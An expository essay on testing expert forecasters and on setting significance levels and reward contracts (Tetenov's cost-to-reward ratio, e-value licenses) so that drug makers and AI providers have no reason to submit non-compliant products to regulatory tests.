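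A permitted set can be very large and still allow a good test. Olszewski and Sandroni exclude only theories whose daily forecasts stay too close to 50%. The forecaster passes if the announced theory gave the actual history at least K times the probability that a fair coin would give it, for a fixed number K. Given enough days, a true theory from the permitted set will probably pass. But if a fair coin generated the weather, every permitted theory would probably fail. So for any randomising strategy there is some history on which it probably fails, and the permitted set includes a theory that predicts that history with certainty.

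One drawback is that the test automatically rejects an expert who truthfully reports one of the excluded theories. It also gives only limited protection, because the ignorant forecaster is likely to fail for at least one permitted process, but not necessarily for the one that generates the weather.

### Unlimited data, limited computing and other escapes

Dekel and Feinberg instead allowed all theories and gave the tester an infinite sequence of outcomes. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes their test with probability 1, and every randomising strategy is certain to fail on uncountably many sequences. The proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms of mathematics. As a result, nobody can work out the verdict even in simple cases, such as when a forecaster gives a 50% chance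 of rain every day, but every third day is dry and it rains on all the others.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, constructed an explicit test that does not need this hypothesis. They start from an infinite list of sequences chosen so that every possible finite history begins at least one of them. Around the i-th sequence the tester draws a neighbourhood of all other sequences that agree with it up to some day. She sets that day late enough for the announced theory to give the neighbourhood a probability of at most 1/2^(k+i), so all the neighbourhoods together have a probability of at most 1/2^k. She does this for every positive integer k, and rejects the theory if the actual sequence isn't on the list and falls inside a neighbourhood for every k. A true theory has no chance of being rejected, since 1/2^k shrinks to zero as k grows. The rejected sequences are still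 spread everywhere, because there are neighbourhoods near every sequence. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that every randomising strategy fails on a set of sequences that is large in the topological sense.

A topologically large set can still have a very small probability. In the 2008 paper they also proved that, for any finite list of models of the weather, an ignorant forecaster can be fairly safe on a set of sequences with probability close to 1 under every model on the list. They explicitly don't claim that their test is likely to reject an ignorant forecaster. The test can be adapted to reject a theory after finitely many days, but the forecaster can choose a strategy that postpones rejection beyond any date fixed in advance. The tester must also ask for the whole theory at the start, because an ignorant forecaster can pass practically any test that uses only day-by-day forecasts, even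 with infinite data, as Shmaya proved in 2008.

The computation required is a more practical obstacle to manipulation. The minimax theorem shows that a winning strategy exists but gives no quick way to find it, and a test of 300 days has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible histories. In 2007, Fortnow and Vohra designed a test that takes a lot of computation to manipulate. Such a test protects the tester only against forecasters with limited computing power, and some tests, such as calibration, have an easy winning strategy.

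An ignorant forecaster can still pass a secret test if the tester draws it at random and the forecaster knows the odds, because the minimax argument still applies. Secrecy helps the tester only if the forecaster can't predict those odds. Adding a second forecaster helps more. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show in *Comparative testing of experts* that if one of two forecasters is a real expert, a simple test can identify which one, to any desired precision and within a fixed time.

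Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2011), in *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued*, questioned whether the tester should want to hire every expert. She needs information that improves her decisions, and an expert who knows the true probabilities may not provide it. They showed that if the possible truths come from a restricted set, a contract can attract experts and deter ignorant forecasters under conditions that again concern convexity. If those conditions fail, an expert may not be valuable to her.

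The case in which the chance of rain is either 20% or 80% illustrates this. Suppose the contract pays 1 if the announced theory's more likely outcome occurs and charges 2 if it doesn't. An expert expects to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Someone who picks a theory by coin toss expects to lose 0.5 whether or not it rains, and any other way of guessing has a larger expected loss under one of the two theories. If every chance from 20% to 80% were possible, the contract would have to reward an expert for reporting 50%, which a tester undecided between 20% and 80% might have assumed anyway. However, the contract doesn't deter an ignorant forecaster who is overconfident, because anyone who goes by expected profit will sign if they are more than about 78% sure which theory is right. A forecaster with no real knowledge who is 90% sure that the chance is 80% would expect a profit of 0.22.

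### Why a product test is different

The impossibility results do not apply to the test with 300 prompts, because the regulator has fixed the hypothesis in advance and the provider's product generates the data. A forecaster, by contrast, chooses the hypothesis that the tester will test but has no influence on the weather. The forecaster in the two-day example passed by varying which history was marked. A provider cannot vary the passing result in this way, because whichever model it submits, it passes only if all 300 answers are harmless.

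The two tests also limit different errors. In the forecaster's test, the null hypothesis is that the announced theory is true, so ε limits the risk of rejecting an expert, but nothing limits the chance that an ignorant forecaster passes. In the provider's test, the null hypothesis is that the product fails the requirement, so α limits the chance that a non-compliant product passes.

The minimax argument therefore fails at its first step, which requires a reply that passes with high probability whatever Nature does. A forecaster can meet this requirement by telling the truth, but a non-compliant provider's best reply is a model whose probability of harm is exactly 1%, which passes 4.9% of the time. Choosing at random among non-compliant models cannot raise the provider's chance of passing above 4.9%, because that chance is an average of the models' individual chances. Such mixing can, however,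 escape some other kinds of rule. The test would also lose its protection if the regulator let the provider announce its own probabilities of harm and promised to pass every honest announcement, because the provider would then choose the hypothesis being tested, as the forecaster does.

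## Setting the significance level from cost and reward, 2016

A non-compliant model has a 4.9% chance of passing the 300-prompt test. Whether a provider submits one depends on what an attempt costs and what a pass is worth. In *An economic theory of statistical testing*, the economist Tetenov (2016) proposed that regulators derive the significance level from these two amounts.

If a product passes with probability q, the provider earns the reward R with that probability and pays the entry cost C in any case, so its expected profit is qR − C. For a non-compliant product q is at most α, so the provider can expect no more than

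αR − C.

This is zero or less whenever α ≤ C/R, so a provider that decides by expected profit has no reason to submit a product it knows to be non-compliant. If a test costs $1 million and a pass is worth $20 million, any level up to 5% is strict enough. If a pass is worth $100 million, the level has to be 1% or lower. The provider of a compliant product makes the same calculation with its higher chance of passing, and enters if that chance exceeds C/R.

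On this view, the test has most of its effect before anyone runs it. The lecture slides *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) describe the test as a deterrent. Its purpose is to make providers act on what they already know about their products, and if it succeeds, nobody submits the bad ones.

### The case for planning for the worst

An earlier draft, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), begins by showing how hard it is to justify the conventional 5% significance level by the harm that errors do. Suppose the regulator counts every wrong approval as K times as bad as every wrong rejection and wants to limit its worst possible loss. A 5% test can then be the right choice if K is 19, and a 1% test if K is 99. But this counts approving a slightly inferior product as just as bad as approving a gravely harmful one. If the loss instead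 grows with the difference in quality, K has to be 102 to justify a 5% test and 970 to justify a 1% test. A K of 3, which is closer to ordinary loss aversion, leads to a 34% test.

Tetenov keeps the worst-case approach, known as the minimax criterion, but lets the provider decide whether to enter, so the test can affect which products arrive. If products arrived regardless of the test, the worst case would be a harmful product, and the regulator could rule out a loss only by rejecting everything.

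1. The regulator's payoff is zero if no product reaches the market, negative if a non-compliant product does, and positive if a compliant one does.
2. Against a non-compliant provider, no rule can give the regulator more than zero. So no rule has a worst case better than zero.
3. If α is below C/R, non-compliant providers stay away and the payoff is zero. Compliant providers bring zero or more. The worst case is therefore zero, which is the best possible.

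Rejecting everything also has a worst case of zero, but it keeps out every good product. Tetenov shows that the test with a significance level of exactly C/R is the only minimax rule that no other rule improves on, provided that better products tend to produce better results. The argument also explains why hypothesis tests limit the probability of a wrong approval regardless of how much harm it would do. If non-compliant providers stay out, the harm their products would have caused makes no difference.

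The worst case is a market in which almost every potential provider is non-compliant. Tetenov defends assuming this case by pointing out that bad ideas cost almost nothing to produce. Anyone could propose thousands of educational reforms while knowing that they have no merit. A regulator that already deters such people can't count them, because they never apply. If it still has a reasonable estimate of their share, it should set the significance level above C/R. This lets in some slightly bad products but approves more of the good ones. As the estimated share of bad products approaches 100%, the best level falls to C/R.

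### A drug trial and a prompt test

Bates and colleagues illustrate the effect of R with a clinical trial that costs $10 million. An ineffective drug passes 5% of the time and an effective one 80% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million (0.05 × $100 million − $10 million), so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects a profit of $40 million. Suppose there are twenty ineffective drugs for every effective one, and all are tested. On average, one ineffective drug is approved for every 0.8 effective drugs, so 56% of approved drugs don't work.

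The trial is the same in both cases. In this model, every approved drug is effective when the reward is just below $200 million, where C/R equals 5%, but more than half are ineffective when it is just above. The conventional 5% level is therefore too loose for a reward of $1 billion. Bates and colleagues cut the ineffective drug's chance of approval to 0.5% in that case, which turns its expected profit into a loss of $5 million, though the inequality would allow 1%. If the trial's result follows a normal distribution and its size stays the same, moving from 5% to 1% lowers the effective drug's chance of passing from 80% to about 56%. With a reward of $100 million, 5% is stricter than necessary, and the regulator could relax the level to 10%, which would let the effective drug pass about 89% of the time.

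The same calculation applies to the test with 300 prompts. Let C be $1 million and R $100 million, so C/R is 1%. A provider whose model gives harmful answers 1% of the time expects a profit of 0.049 × $100 million − $1 million, or $3.9 million. The table shows what happens when the regulator requires more clean answers while C stays the same.

| Clean prompts required | Expected profit, model at 1% | Models worth submitting | Model at 0.1% passes |
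|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $3.9 million | harm rate below about 1.5% | 74% |
| 459 | −$8,000 | harm rate below 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | −$1.0 million | harm rate below about 0.46% | 37% |

With 300 prompts, the unwanted entrants are models that narrowly miss the requirement, because a model at 2% passes too rarely to be worth the fee. With 1,000 prompts, the test deters compliant providers, because a provider whose model is at 0.5% can no longer expect to cover its costs. The cutoff between entering and staying out matches the legal limit only at 459 prompts.

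The regulator could also keep the 300 prompts and change the fee or the reward. A fee of just over $4.9 million would remove the profit, as would a cap of about $20 million on the reward. The provider of the model at 0.1% would prefer the higher fee to the longer test. It would expect to make about $69 million instead of $62 million, because its model would pass more often. A small company that can't raise $4.9 million would prefer the longer test.

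### Charging for every attempt

A fee also deals with repetition. Tetenov notes that if playing once is unprofitable, playing many times and keeping the best result is unprofitable too. Suppose the provider pays C for each attempt, faces new prompts each time, and stops at its first pass or after n attempts. Its chance of passing at least once is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, and the average number of attempts it pays for is that chance divided by α. Its expected profit is therefore

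[1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] × (R − C/α).

The number of attempts appears only in the first factor, which is always positive. The provider therefore expects a profit only if the second factor is positive, which requires α to be greater than C/R. With 459 prompts, a provider that makes up to twenty attempts with a model at 1% has an 18% chance of success. It pays an average of $18.2 million in fees for an expected reward of $18.1 million. With 300 prompts, the same plan has an expected profit of about $50 million.

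The regulator doesn't need to know how many attempts a provider makes, or under how many names, as long as the provider pays for each one, whereas the Bonferroni correction depends on an honest count. Honest providers also benefit, because a model at 0.1% that fails by bad luck can be retested on the same terms, and its chance of passing within two attempts is 86%. The fee removes the motive for repeated attempts but doesn't prevent them. A provider that ignores the odds and makes twenty attempts with a model at 1% still has an 18% chance of passing.

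The argument fails if one fee buys several attempts. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2026) gives the general rule for a company that tests several treatments, or one treatment in several groups of patients, in a single study. The right significance level for each hypothesis is the cost of the whole study divided by the product of the number of hypotheses and the reward for each success. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of hypotheses, the number cancels out and no correction is needed. If the cost is fixed, the rule becomes the Bonferroni correction.

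Clinical trials fall between these extremes. Using published cost data, Viviano and colleagues calculate that if a 5% significance level is right for one hypothesis, 3.2% is right for two and 2.6% for three, and that the level never needs to go below 1.4%, however many hypotheses are tested. Those figures imply that each extra hypothesis adds about 28% of the cost of a single-hypothesis trial. An AI company that could test any number of variants for a single fee would be close to the Bonferroni extreme, since each extra variant would cost very little.

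The provider must also owe the whole fee before it sees any answers. If it could pay for the 459 prompts one at a time and quit at the first harmful answer, testing a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time would take 99 prompts on average and cost about $216,000 instead of $1 million. Submitting that model would bring an expected profit of nearly $800,000, even though α would not change.

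A fee deters a provider only if the test result is still uncertain when the provider pays, so reusing test items can defeat the fee completely. A provider that has a copy of the prompts can test its variants privately for little more than the cost of computing. If each variant has a 1% failure rate and their results are independent, about one in a hundred will give 459 clean answers. If the official test uses the same prompts and the model repeats its answers, that variant is almost certain to pass. The provider then pays the $1 million fee once and collects $100 million.

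### What the ratio implies for drugs

Tetenov applied the ratio to phase III trials. An average trial cost of $119.2 million and an average profit of $802 million per approved drug give a significance level of 14.9%. The profit figure is actually the average research and development spending per approved drug, which an analysis of sales had found to be about equal to average profit. Sales in the top tenth of drugs are 5.5 times the average, and for those drugs the level falls to 2.7%. A single test at 5% would therefore be stricter than necessary for the average drug and too loose for a best-seller. Tetenov had no figures for individual drugs, so could not say how the ratio varies among them.

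Bates and colleagues worked in the other direction, calculating what a company would expect to earn from a placebo. They simplified the FDA's practice into three protocols. The standard one requires two trials, each with a two-sided p-value below 0.05 and a result in the drug's favour, so a placebo passes with probability 0.025², or 0.0625%. The "modernized" protocol requires one trial at the 1% level, and the "high-discretion accelerated" protocol requires only one success in two trials. They assumed a total trial cost of $50 million.

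| Protocol | Chance that a placebo passes | Profit if approved: $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| Modernized | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Accelerated | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |
| *Highest deterrent level (C/R)* | | *5%* | *0.5%* | *0.05%* |

Bates and colleagues regard $1 billion to $10 billion as typical. In that range the standard protocol deters easily but the accelerated protocol doesn't, though they say the accelerated protocol is looser than the FDA's usual behaviour. Their example of an approval on such thin evidence is the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which had one trial with a significant result and one without.

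The $50 million trial cost is deliberately low, because a company that knows its drug is a placebo would run the cheapest trial it could. The paper also cites an estimate of $255 million for the average phase III cost. At that cost, the standard protocol would deter even a company expecting $100 billion, but the accelerated one would still offer an expected profit of about $240 million on a $10 billion drug. The finding about loose standards therefore depends less on the cost estimate than the finding about blockbusters does.

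The standard protocol is no longer the FDA's default. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary, two senior FDA officials, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the agency would normally require one trial together with confirmatory evidence. They put the cost of such a trial at $30 million to $150 million, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*. If a single trial at the two-sided 5% level were the only safeguard, a placebo would pass 2.5% of the time. Submitting one would become profitable once the reward exceeded $1.2 billion for a $30 million trial, or $6 billion for a $150 million trial.

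That overstates the risk, since the FDA also weighs the confirmatory evidence. Bates and colleagues cite a review of single-trial approvals from 2012 to 2016, outside cancer and rare diseases, in which every drug had a p-value below 0.005. The change in practice may also be modest. About 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs approved in the past five years already relied on one study, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). Janet Woodcock, a former head of the FDA's drug centre, told reporters that the policy would mainly affect drugs for common diseases. Some of those drugs have very large markets, and for them the inequality requires a stricter test.

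These calculations leave out much that would make submitting a placebo less profitable than the table suggests. Bates and colleagues mention lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation, insurers' reluctance to pay for a drug with marginal evidence, and any further evidence the FDA may demand. The calculations also treat the trial's size as fixed, whereas *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) lets the company choose it.

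A more doubtful simplification is that the company knows whether its drug works. Tetenov proves that the rule still protects the regulator when providers are unsure, but only under extra conditions, one of which is that the reward must not rise faster and faster with quality. In a counterexample that breaks this condition, a trial costs 0.5, and approval is worth nothing for a harmful product, 1 for a product with no effect and 10 for a good one. The rule sets the level at 0.5/1, or 50%. A good product then passes 84% of the time and a harmful one 16%. A provider who thinks its product is 90% likely to be harmful and 10% likely to be good expects a profit of 0.1 × 0.84 × 10 − 0.5 = 0.34, so it runs the trial. A harmful product is less likely to pass, but the product is nine times as likely to be harmful as good, so the public loses on average. Products that will probably fail but would have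 a very large market if they worked fit this description.

### Hidden amounts, unequal rewards and lax tests

To use C/R, a regulator has to know both the cost and the reward. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) cites a median cost of $48 million for a pivotal trial, with the middle half of trials between $20 million and $102 million, but uses $200 million because other estimates are higher. Even with costs limited to that middle half, rewards of $1 billion to $10 billion give ratios from 0.2% to about 10%. A cautious regulator would choose 0.2%, which requires 619 clean answers in the prompt test. The model with a 0.1% failure rate then passes only 54% of the time.

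The problem is smaller when the regulator both charges the fee and caps the reward, as Singh, Rodemann and colleagues assume for AI, but a cap on prices may miss other gains from approval, such as easier access to investors. Bates and colleagues don't need to know R because they let the permitted reward grow with the evidence.

Rewards also differ between firms. The 459-prompt test deters a provider for whom approval is worth $100 million, but a provider that could earn $1 billion with the same non-compliant model still expects a profit of about $8.9 million. To deter both, the regulator must require 688 clean answers from everyone, and the model with a 0.1% failure rate would pass only half the time. The regulator could instead set a separate significance level for each market, and *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* suggests that the FDA might loosen its level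 for less lucrative drugs. Separate levels for each firm would be harder to defend, because two companies with identical models would face different tests. Tetenov points out that a regulator tied to a conventional level can adjust C and R instead, and gives the example of the US Orphan Drug Act, which was meant to lower the cost and raise the reward of developing drugs for rare diseases.

The most serious objection is that the inequality permits a very weak test when C is high. If the fee is $50 million and the reward is $100 million, C/R is 50%, and 69 clean prompts are enough to remove the expected profit from a model that fails on 1% of prompts. A non-compliant provider that submits such a model anyway, because it is optimistic or has a motive other than profit, has a 50% chance of approval.

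Tetenov's 2014 draft covers the extreme case, in which providers know their products' quality exactly and better products earn more. If providers can spend as much on a trial as they would earn from approval of a product with no effect, the regulator does best to approve everyone who spends that sum, whatever the trial's results, because only providers of good products would find it worth paying. The public's safety then depends entirely on providers knowing their own products and caring only about profit.

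C/R doesn't include the harm done by a wrong approval, so a regulator that worries about such harm should set its own upper limit on α and use the ratio only to make the test stricter. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) recommends a level of roughly a quarter of C/R for clinical trials. However, a strict test combined with a high fee can deter providers whose models meet the legal limit. With 300 prompts and a fee of $50 million, the provider of a model at 0.5%, half the legal limit, would pass 22% of the time and expect to lose $28 million, so it would stay out.

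## Rewards that grow with the evidence, 2022

To set the significance level at C/R, a regulator has to know R, which providers usually know better than the regulator does. A pass mark also gives a provider the same reward whether its evidence was barely sufficient or overwhelming. In 2022 Bates and colleagues proposed a contract in which the reward depends on the strength of the evidence and the regulator doesn't need to know R. *Strategic Multi-Agent Resource Allocation via Statistical Contracts* (Chugg, Jordan and Ramdas, 2026) credits that work with starting a field it calls statistical contract theory.

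The regulator publishes a menu of licenses. A license is a rule that gives, for every possible test result, the most that the provider may earn. The provider can decline the whole offer, or it can take these steps:

1. It chooses one license from the menu.
2. It pays C to run the test.
3. The test produces data, which depend on the product's true quality and on chance.
4. The provider may earn up to the amount that its license gives for those data.

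The provider commits to a license before seeing any data. The contract is incentive-aligned if no license on the menu is worth more than C, on average, to a non-compliant provider. An ordinary pass mark is a menu with one license, which gives R for a pass and nothing for a fail. It is incentive-aligned only if α is at most C/R.

### Scoring the 300 answers

Bates and colleagues build their licenses from e-values. An e-value is a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 whenever the null hypothesis is true. A high score is evidence against the null hypothesis. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a game that is fair or unfavorable if the null hypothesis is true.

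A common e-value is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under a rival hypothesis divided by their probability under the null hypothesis. For the test with 300 prompts, suppose the null hypothesis is a harm rate of 1% and the rival is a rate of 0.1%. The e-value starts at 1. A clean answer has a probability of 0.999 under the rival hypothesis and 0.99 under the null, so it multiplies the e-value by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. A harmful answer multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. After 300 clean answers, the e-value is about 15.1. If one of the 300 answers is harmful, it is about 1.5, and if two are, it is about 0.15. A model needs about 254 more clean answers to offset one harmful answer.

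To be an e-value, the score must average at most 1 for every harm rate of 1% or more. For one answer from a model with harm rate p, the average multiplier is

(1 − p) × 0.999/0.99 + p × 0.1 = 1.00909 − 0.90909p.

This equals 1 when p is 1% and falls as p rises. If the answers are independent, the average score after 300 of them is this number to the power of 300. That average is 0.065 when p is 2%, 1 when p is 1%, 3.9 when p is 0.5% and 11.5 when p is 0.1%.

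An e-value can also serve as an ordinary test. By Markov's inequality, a basic result about averages, such a score reaches 1/α with probability at most α when the null hypothesis is true. A regulator working at the 5% level would therefore require a score of 20. A clean run of 300 scores only 15.1, which falls short even though its p-value is 0.049, because the inequality uses only the score's average. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, acknowledge that tests based on typical e-values may be less powerful than those based on p-values. They also point out that any test can be rewritten as an e-value without losing power, by scoring a pass as 1/α and a fail as 0. In the prompt test, this gives a clean run a score of 20.4 and anything else a score of 0.

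### Turning scores into licenses

The 2022 paper's central result is that a menu is incentive-aligned exactly when every license on it, divided by C, is an e-value. The proof has two steps, in which f stands for a license.

- If f/C is an e-value, it averages at most 1 for every non-compliant product. So f averages at most C, and the provider's profit, f − C, averages zero or less.
- If the menu is incentive-aligned, f averages at most C for every non-compliant product. So f/C averages at most 1, and since a license can't be negative, f/C is an e-value.

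The result is little more than a division by the entry cost, C, and Bates and colleagues call it straightforward. It is useful because statisticians have already worked out e-values for many kinds of data, and a regulator can turn any of them into a license by multiplying it by C.

The table applies this to the 300 prompts, with C set at $1 million. The clean-run license uses the all-or-nothing score, and the sliding license uses the likelihood ratio. The other two licenses depend on the p-value, P.

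| License | No harmful answers | One | Two | Average for a model at 1% | Average for a model at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-run | $20.4 million | $0 | $0 | $1.0 million | $15.1 million |
| Sliding | $15.1 million | $1.5 million | $0.15 million | $1.0 million | $11.5 million |
| C/(2√P) | $2.3 million | $1.1 million | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | $1.95 million |
| C/P | $20.4 million | $5.1 million | $2.4 million | $3.0 million | $16.3 million |

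Ramdas and Wang warn against the C/P license, which looks like a natural way to reward a small p-value. It would give the provider of a model at 1% an expected profit of $2 million, and with continuous data its average value to a non-compliant provider is infinite. They show that C/(2√P) is safe, but in the prompt test it gives the provider of a very good model an expected profit of less than $1 million.

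The regulator has to check a license against every non-compliant product, including those far from the limit. Suppose a provider proposed a license worth $900 million if ten or more of the 300 answers are harmful. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time would reach ten in only about one in a thousand tests, so the license would be worth about $0.9 million on average and seems acceptable. But if the model gave harmful answers 5% of the time, the provider would collect the $900 million in more than nine out of ten tests.

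Other errors are harder to spot. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) considers a license whose formula relies on the provider's own figure for how much its measurements vary. A provider with an ineffective product can profit by understating that figure. In the prompt test, the same problem comes from families of similar prompts. If they raise the chance of a clean run for a model at 1% from 4.9% to about 12%, as in the earlier example, the clean-run license is worth about $2.4 million to its provider. The regulator would have to include correlated answers in the null hypothesis and reduce the license accordingly.

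### Why the regulator should offer every such license

Bates and colleagues extend Tetenov's worst-case argument from pass marks to menus of any kind. Like him, they count the approval of a non-compliant product as a loss and that of a compliant one as a gain. They also assume that the gain has a limit and that a larger license never reduces the gain or the loss. They call a menu maximin if its worst result, over all possible mixes of providers, is at least as good as the worst result of any other menu. They prove that a menu is maximin if and only if it is incentive-aligned.

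Half of the proof follows Tetenov: an incentive-aligned menu never does worse than zero, and no menu can guarantee more.

The other half concerns menus that are not incentive-aligned, such as a flat $100 million for a clean run of 300. Suppose approving a model at 0.1% does as much good as approving a model at 1% does harm. Both kinds of provider enter, and compliant providers' models pass 74% of the time, while non-compliant providers' models pass 4.9% of the time. The public then loses on average once non-compliant providers outnumber compliant ones by more than 15 to 1. If good models did more good, the ratio would have to be higher, but because the gain has a limit, some ratio always produces a loss.

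The proof assumes that a provider with an expected profit of exactly zero stays out. Under the clean-run and sliding licenses, a provider whose model is at exactly 1% has an expected profit of zero. A regulator that doesn't want to rely on this assumption could reduce every license by 1%. Chugg and colleagues give an extreme case in which each provider simply gets its entry cost back. This contract is incentive-aligned, but non-compliant providers lose nothing by entering. If they make up 90% of the entrants and every entrant has the same cost, they receive 90% of the total payout. For contracts with many competing providers, Chugg and colleagues therefore also limit the expected share of the payout that goes to non-compliant ones.

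The maximin theorem doesn't distinguish useful menus from useless ones, since a menu of worthless licenses is also incentive-aligned. To choose among incentive-aligned menus, Bates and colleagues assume that the public's benefit from a compliant product rises linearly with the value of the license. Only compliant providers enter, and each picks the license with the highest expected value for its own product, which is therefore also the best one for the public. Adding another incentive-aligned license can't make the choice worse, so the best menu contains all of them, whatever the mix of providers. The regulator doesn't have to list these infinitely many licenses, because a provider can propose one and the regulator can check that its average value is at most C for every non-compliant product.

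The straight line is plausible for a drug, whose benefit to patients grows roughly with its sales, but less plausible for a product that provides most of its benefit early. Suppose the public gets the whole benefit of an AI model from the first $1 million of its permitted earnings. A model at 0.1% reaches that amount in 96% of tests under the sliding license but only 74% under the clean-run license. The provider still prefers the clean-run license because it is worth more to the provider on average, so the regulator would do better to leave it off the menu. Even then, the full menu attracts at least as many compliant providers as any other incentive-aligned menu.

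### What the provider chooses

Suppose a provider knows that its model is at 0.1%, cares only about expected profit, and can earn at most R in its market, whatever its license allows. It can choose any license whose average value for a non-compliant model is at most $1 million. It wants the one with the highest average value for its own model, with any value above R counted as R.

The provider can treat that $1 million as a budget. Each dollar the license pays for a clean run uses up 4.9 cents of the budget, because a model at 1% has a clean run 4.9% of the time. The same dollar is worth 74 cents to the provider, whose own model has a clean run 74% of the time. A dollar for exactly one harmful answer uses up 14.9 cents and is worth 22 cents, and a dollar for two uses up 22.4 cents and is worth 3.3 cents. Dividing the value by the budget used gives 15.1, 1.5 and 0.15, which are the likelihood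 ratios again. The provider should therefore raise the amount for a clean run to R before spending any of the budget on a run with one harmful answer.

The general argument has the same form. Bates and colleagues divide the license by R, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for each test result, and treat that number as the probability of passing with that result. The limit on the license's average value becomes a limit of C/R on the significance level, and the provider's goal becomes to maximize power. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that the most powerful test at a given level passes the results whose likelihood ratio is above some threshold. The provider's best license therefore gives R above the threshold and nothing below it. This is a pass/fail test at C/R, the level Tetenov recommends, except that the provider has chosen it.

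With a count of harmful answers, the match is not always exact. If R is $5 million, C/R is 20%. The provider can then choose a license that gives $5 million for at most one harmful answer, and a model that answers harmfully 1% of the time has a 19.8% chance of that result. If R is $100 million, C/R is 1%, and no result from 300 prompts is rare enough. The provider does best with the clean-run license, which lets it earn only $20.4 million of the $100 million.

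So a provider that cares only about expected profit prefers a single large prize to a reward that rises gradually with the evidence. Under the contract, a larger prize requires passing a stricter test. Gradual licenses suit providers that dislike risk or that collect their evidence over several rounds.

### What the menu adds to a well-set threshold

If the regulator knows R, and R is the same for everyone, it can set the threshold at C/R itself and gain nothing by offering a menu to providers of this kind. The menu helps when rewards differ or the regulator can't observe them. A single threshold strict enough for both a $100 million market and a $1 billion market was 688 clean answers, which a model at 0.1% gives only half the time. With a menu, the regulator can offer two licenses for the same 688 prompts:

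- up to $1 billion if no answer is harmful;
- up to $100 million if at most one answer is harmful.

A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has a 0.10% chance of giving none in the test and a 0.79% chance of giving at most one, so either license is worth slightly less than $1 million to its provider. Each firm chooses its own license, so the regulator doesn't have to ask how large its market is. The firm with the smaller market chooses the $100 million license, and if its model is at 0.1%, it now passes 85% of the time instead of 50%. A firm with the larger market and an equally good model chooses the $1 billion license, which is worth about $502 million to it on average, compared with $85 million for the $100 million license.

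The provider can also use what it knows about its product to choose the form of the test. This matters little when the evidence is a count of harmful answers, because every compliant provider wants a low count. It could matter more for a drug that strongly helps one group of patients, since the company could choose a license that rewards improvement in that group. However, the regulator can't treat the choice of license as an honest report of quality because, as Ramdas shows, some menus of licenses reward exaggeration. Getting honest reports takes a more carefully designed menu, such as the one in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), which ties each reported belief to its own threshold, reward and cost.

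Bates and colleagues compare the full menu with a fixed 5% test in a simple drug trial. The trial produces one number, drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of 0 for an ineffective drug or 1 for an effective one. They consider two markets, one worth five times the cost of the trial and the other fifty times. The approval rates in the table follow from these distributions.

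| Reward | Rule | Significance level | Do ineffective drugs enter? | Effective drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5C | Fixed test | 5% | No | 26% |
| 5C | Full menu | 20% | No | 56% |
| 50C | Fixed test | 5% | Yes | 26% |
| 50C | Full menu | 2% | No | 15% |

In the smaller market, the fixed test is stricter than it needs to be. On Bates and colleagues' own assumptions, the menu more than doubles the share of effective drugs approved there, although they describe its power as "slightly higher".

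In the larger market, the menu keeps ineffective drugs out but also approves fewer effective ones. Whether this benefits the public depends on how common ineffective drugs are and how much good an effective one does. In the values Bates and colleagues take from earlier research, approving an effective drug for a severe disease does ten times as much good as approving an ineffective one does harm. For a milder disease, the ratio is only four-sevenths. With these values, the fixed test is better for the public until ineffective drugs make up about 96% of candidates for the severe disease, or about 56% for the milder one. It does net harm only when their share exceeds about 98% and 75%, respectively. The menu never does net harm, but a regulator with good reason to think that half the candidates for a severe disease work would be giving up many useful drugs for that guarantee. The trial in this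 example is much weaker than a typical confirmatory trial, so its approval rates don't predict those of real drugs.

### What the contract takes for granted

The analysis assumes that the provider knows its product's quality exactly, though Bates and colleagues concede that drug companies seldom do. Consider a provider that is 90% sure its model is at 1% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is at 0.1%. The clean-run license is worth 0.9 × $1 million + 0.1 × $15.1 million to it, or about $2.4 million, so it pays the $1 million and enters. If many providers are in this position and their beliefs are accurate, about 37% of the models that pass will be non-compliant. Incentive alignment keeps out only providers that are sure, or nearly sure, that their products are non-compliant. Bates and colleagues treat it as a minimum standard and leave open how much stricter the test should be when providers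 are uncertain.

The regulator must also be able to enforce the cap on earnings, and the FDA doesn't cap prices or profits. Suppose the firm with a $1 billion market could take the $100 million license for 688 prompts and then earn the full $1 billion after a pass. With a model at 1%, it would pay a $1 million fee for a 0.79% chance of earning $1 billion, which has an expected value of $7.9 million. Without enforceable caps, the regulator can only approve or reject, so it again needs to know R.

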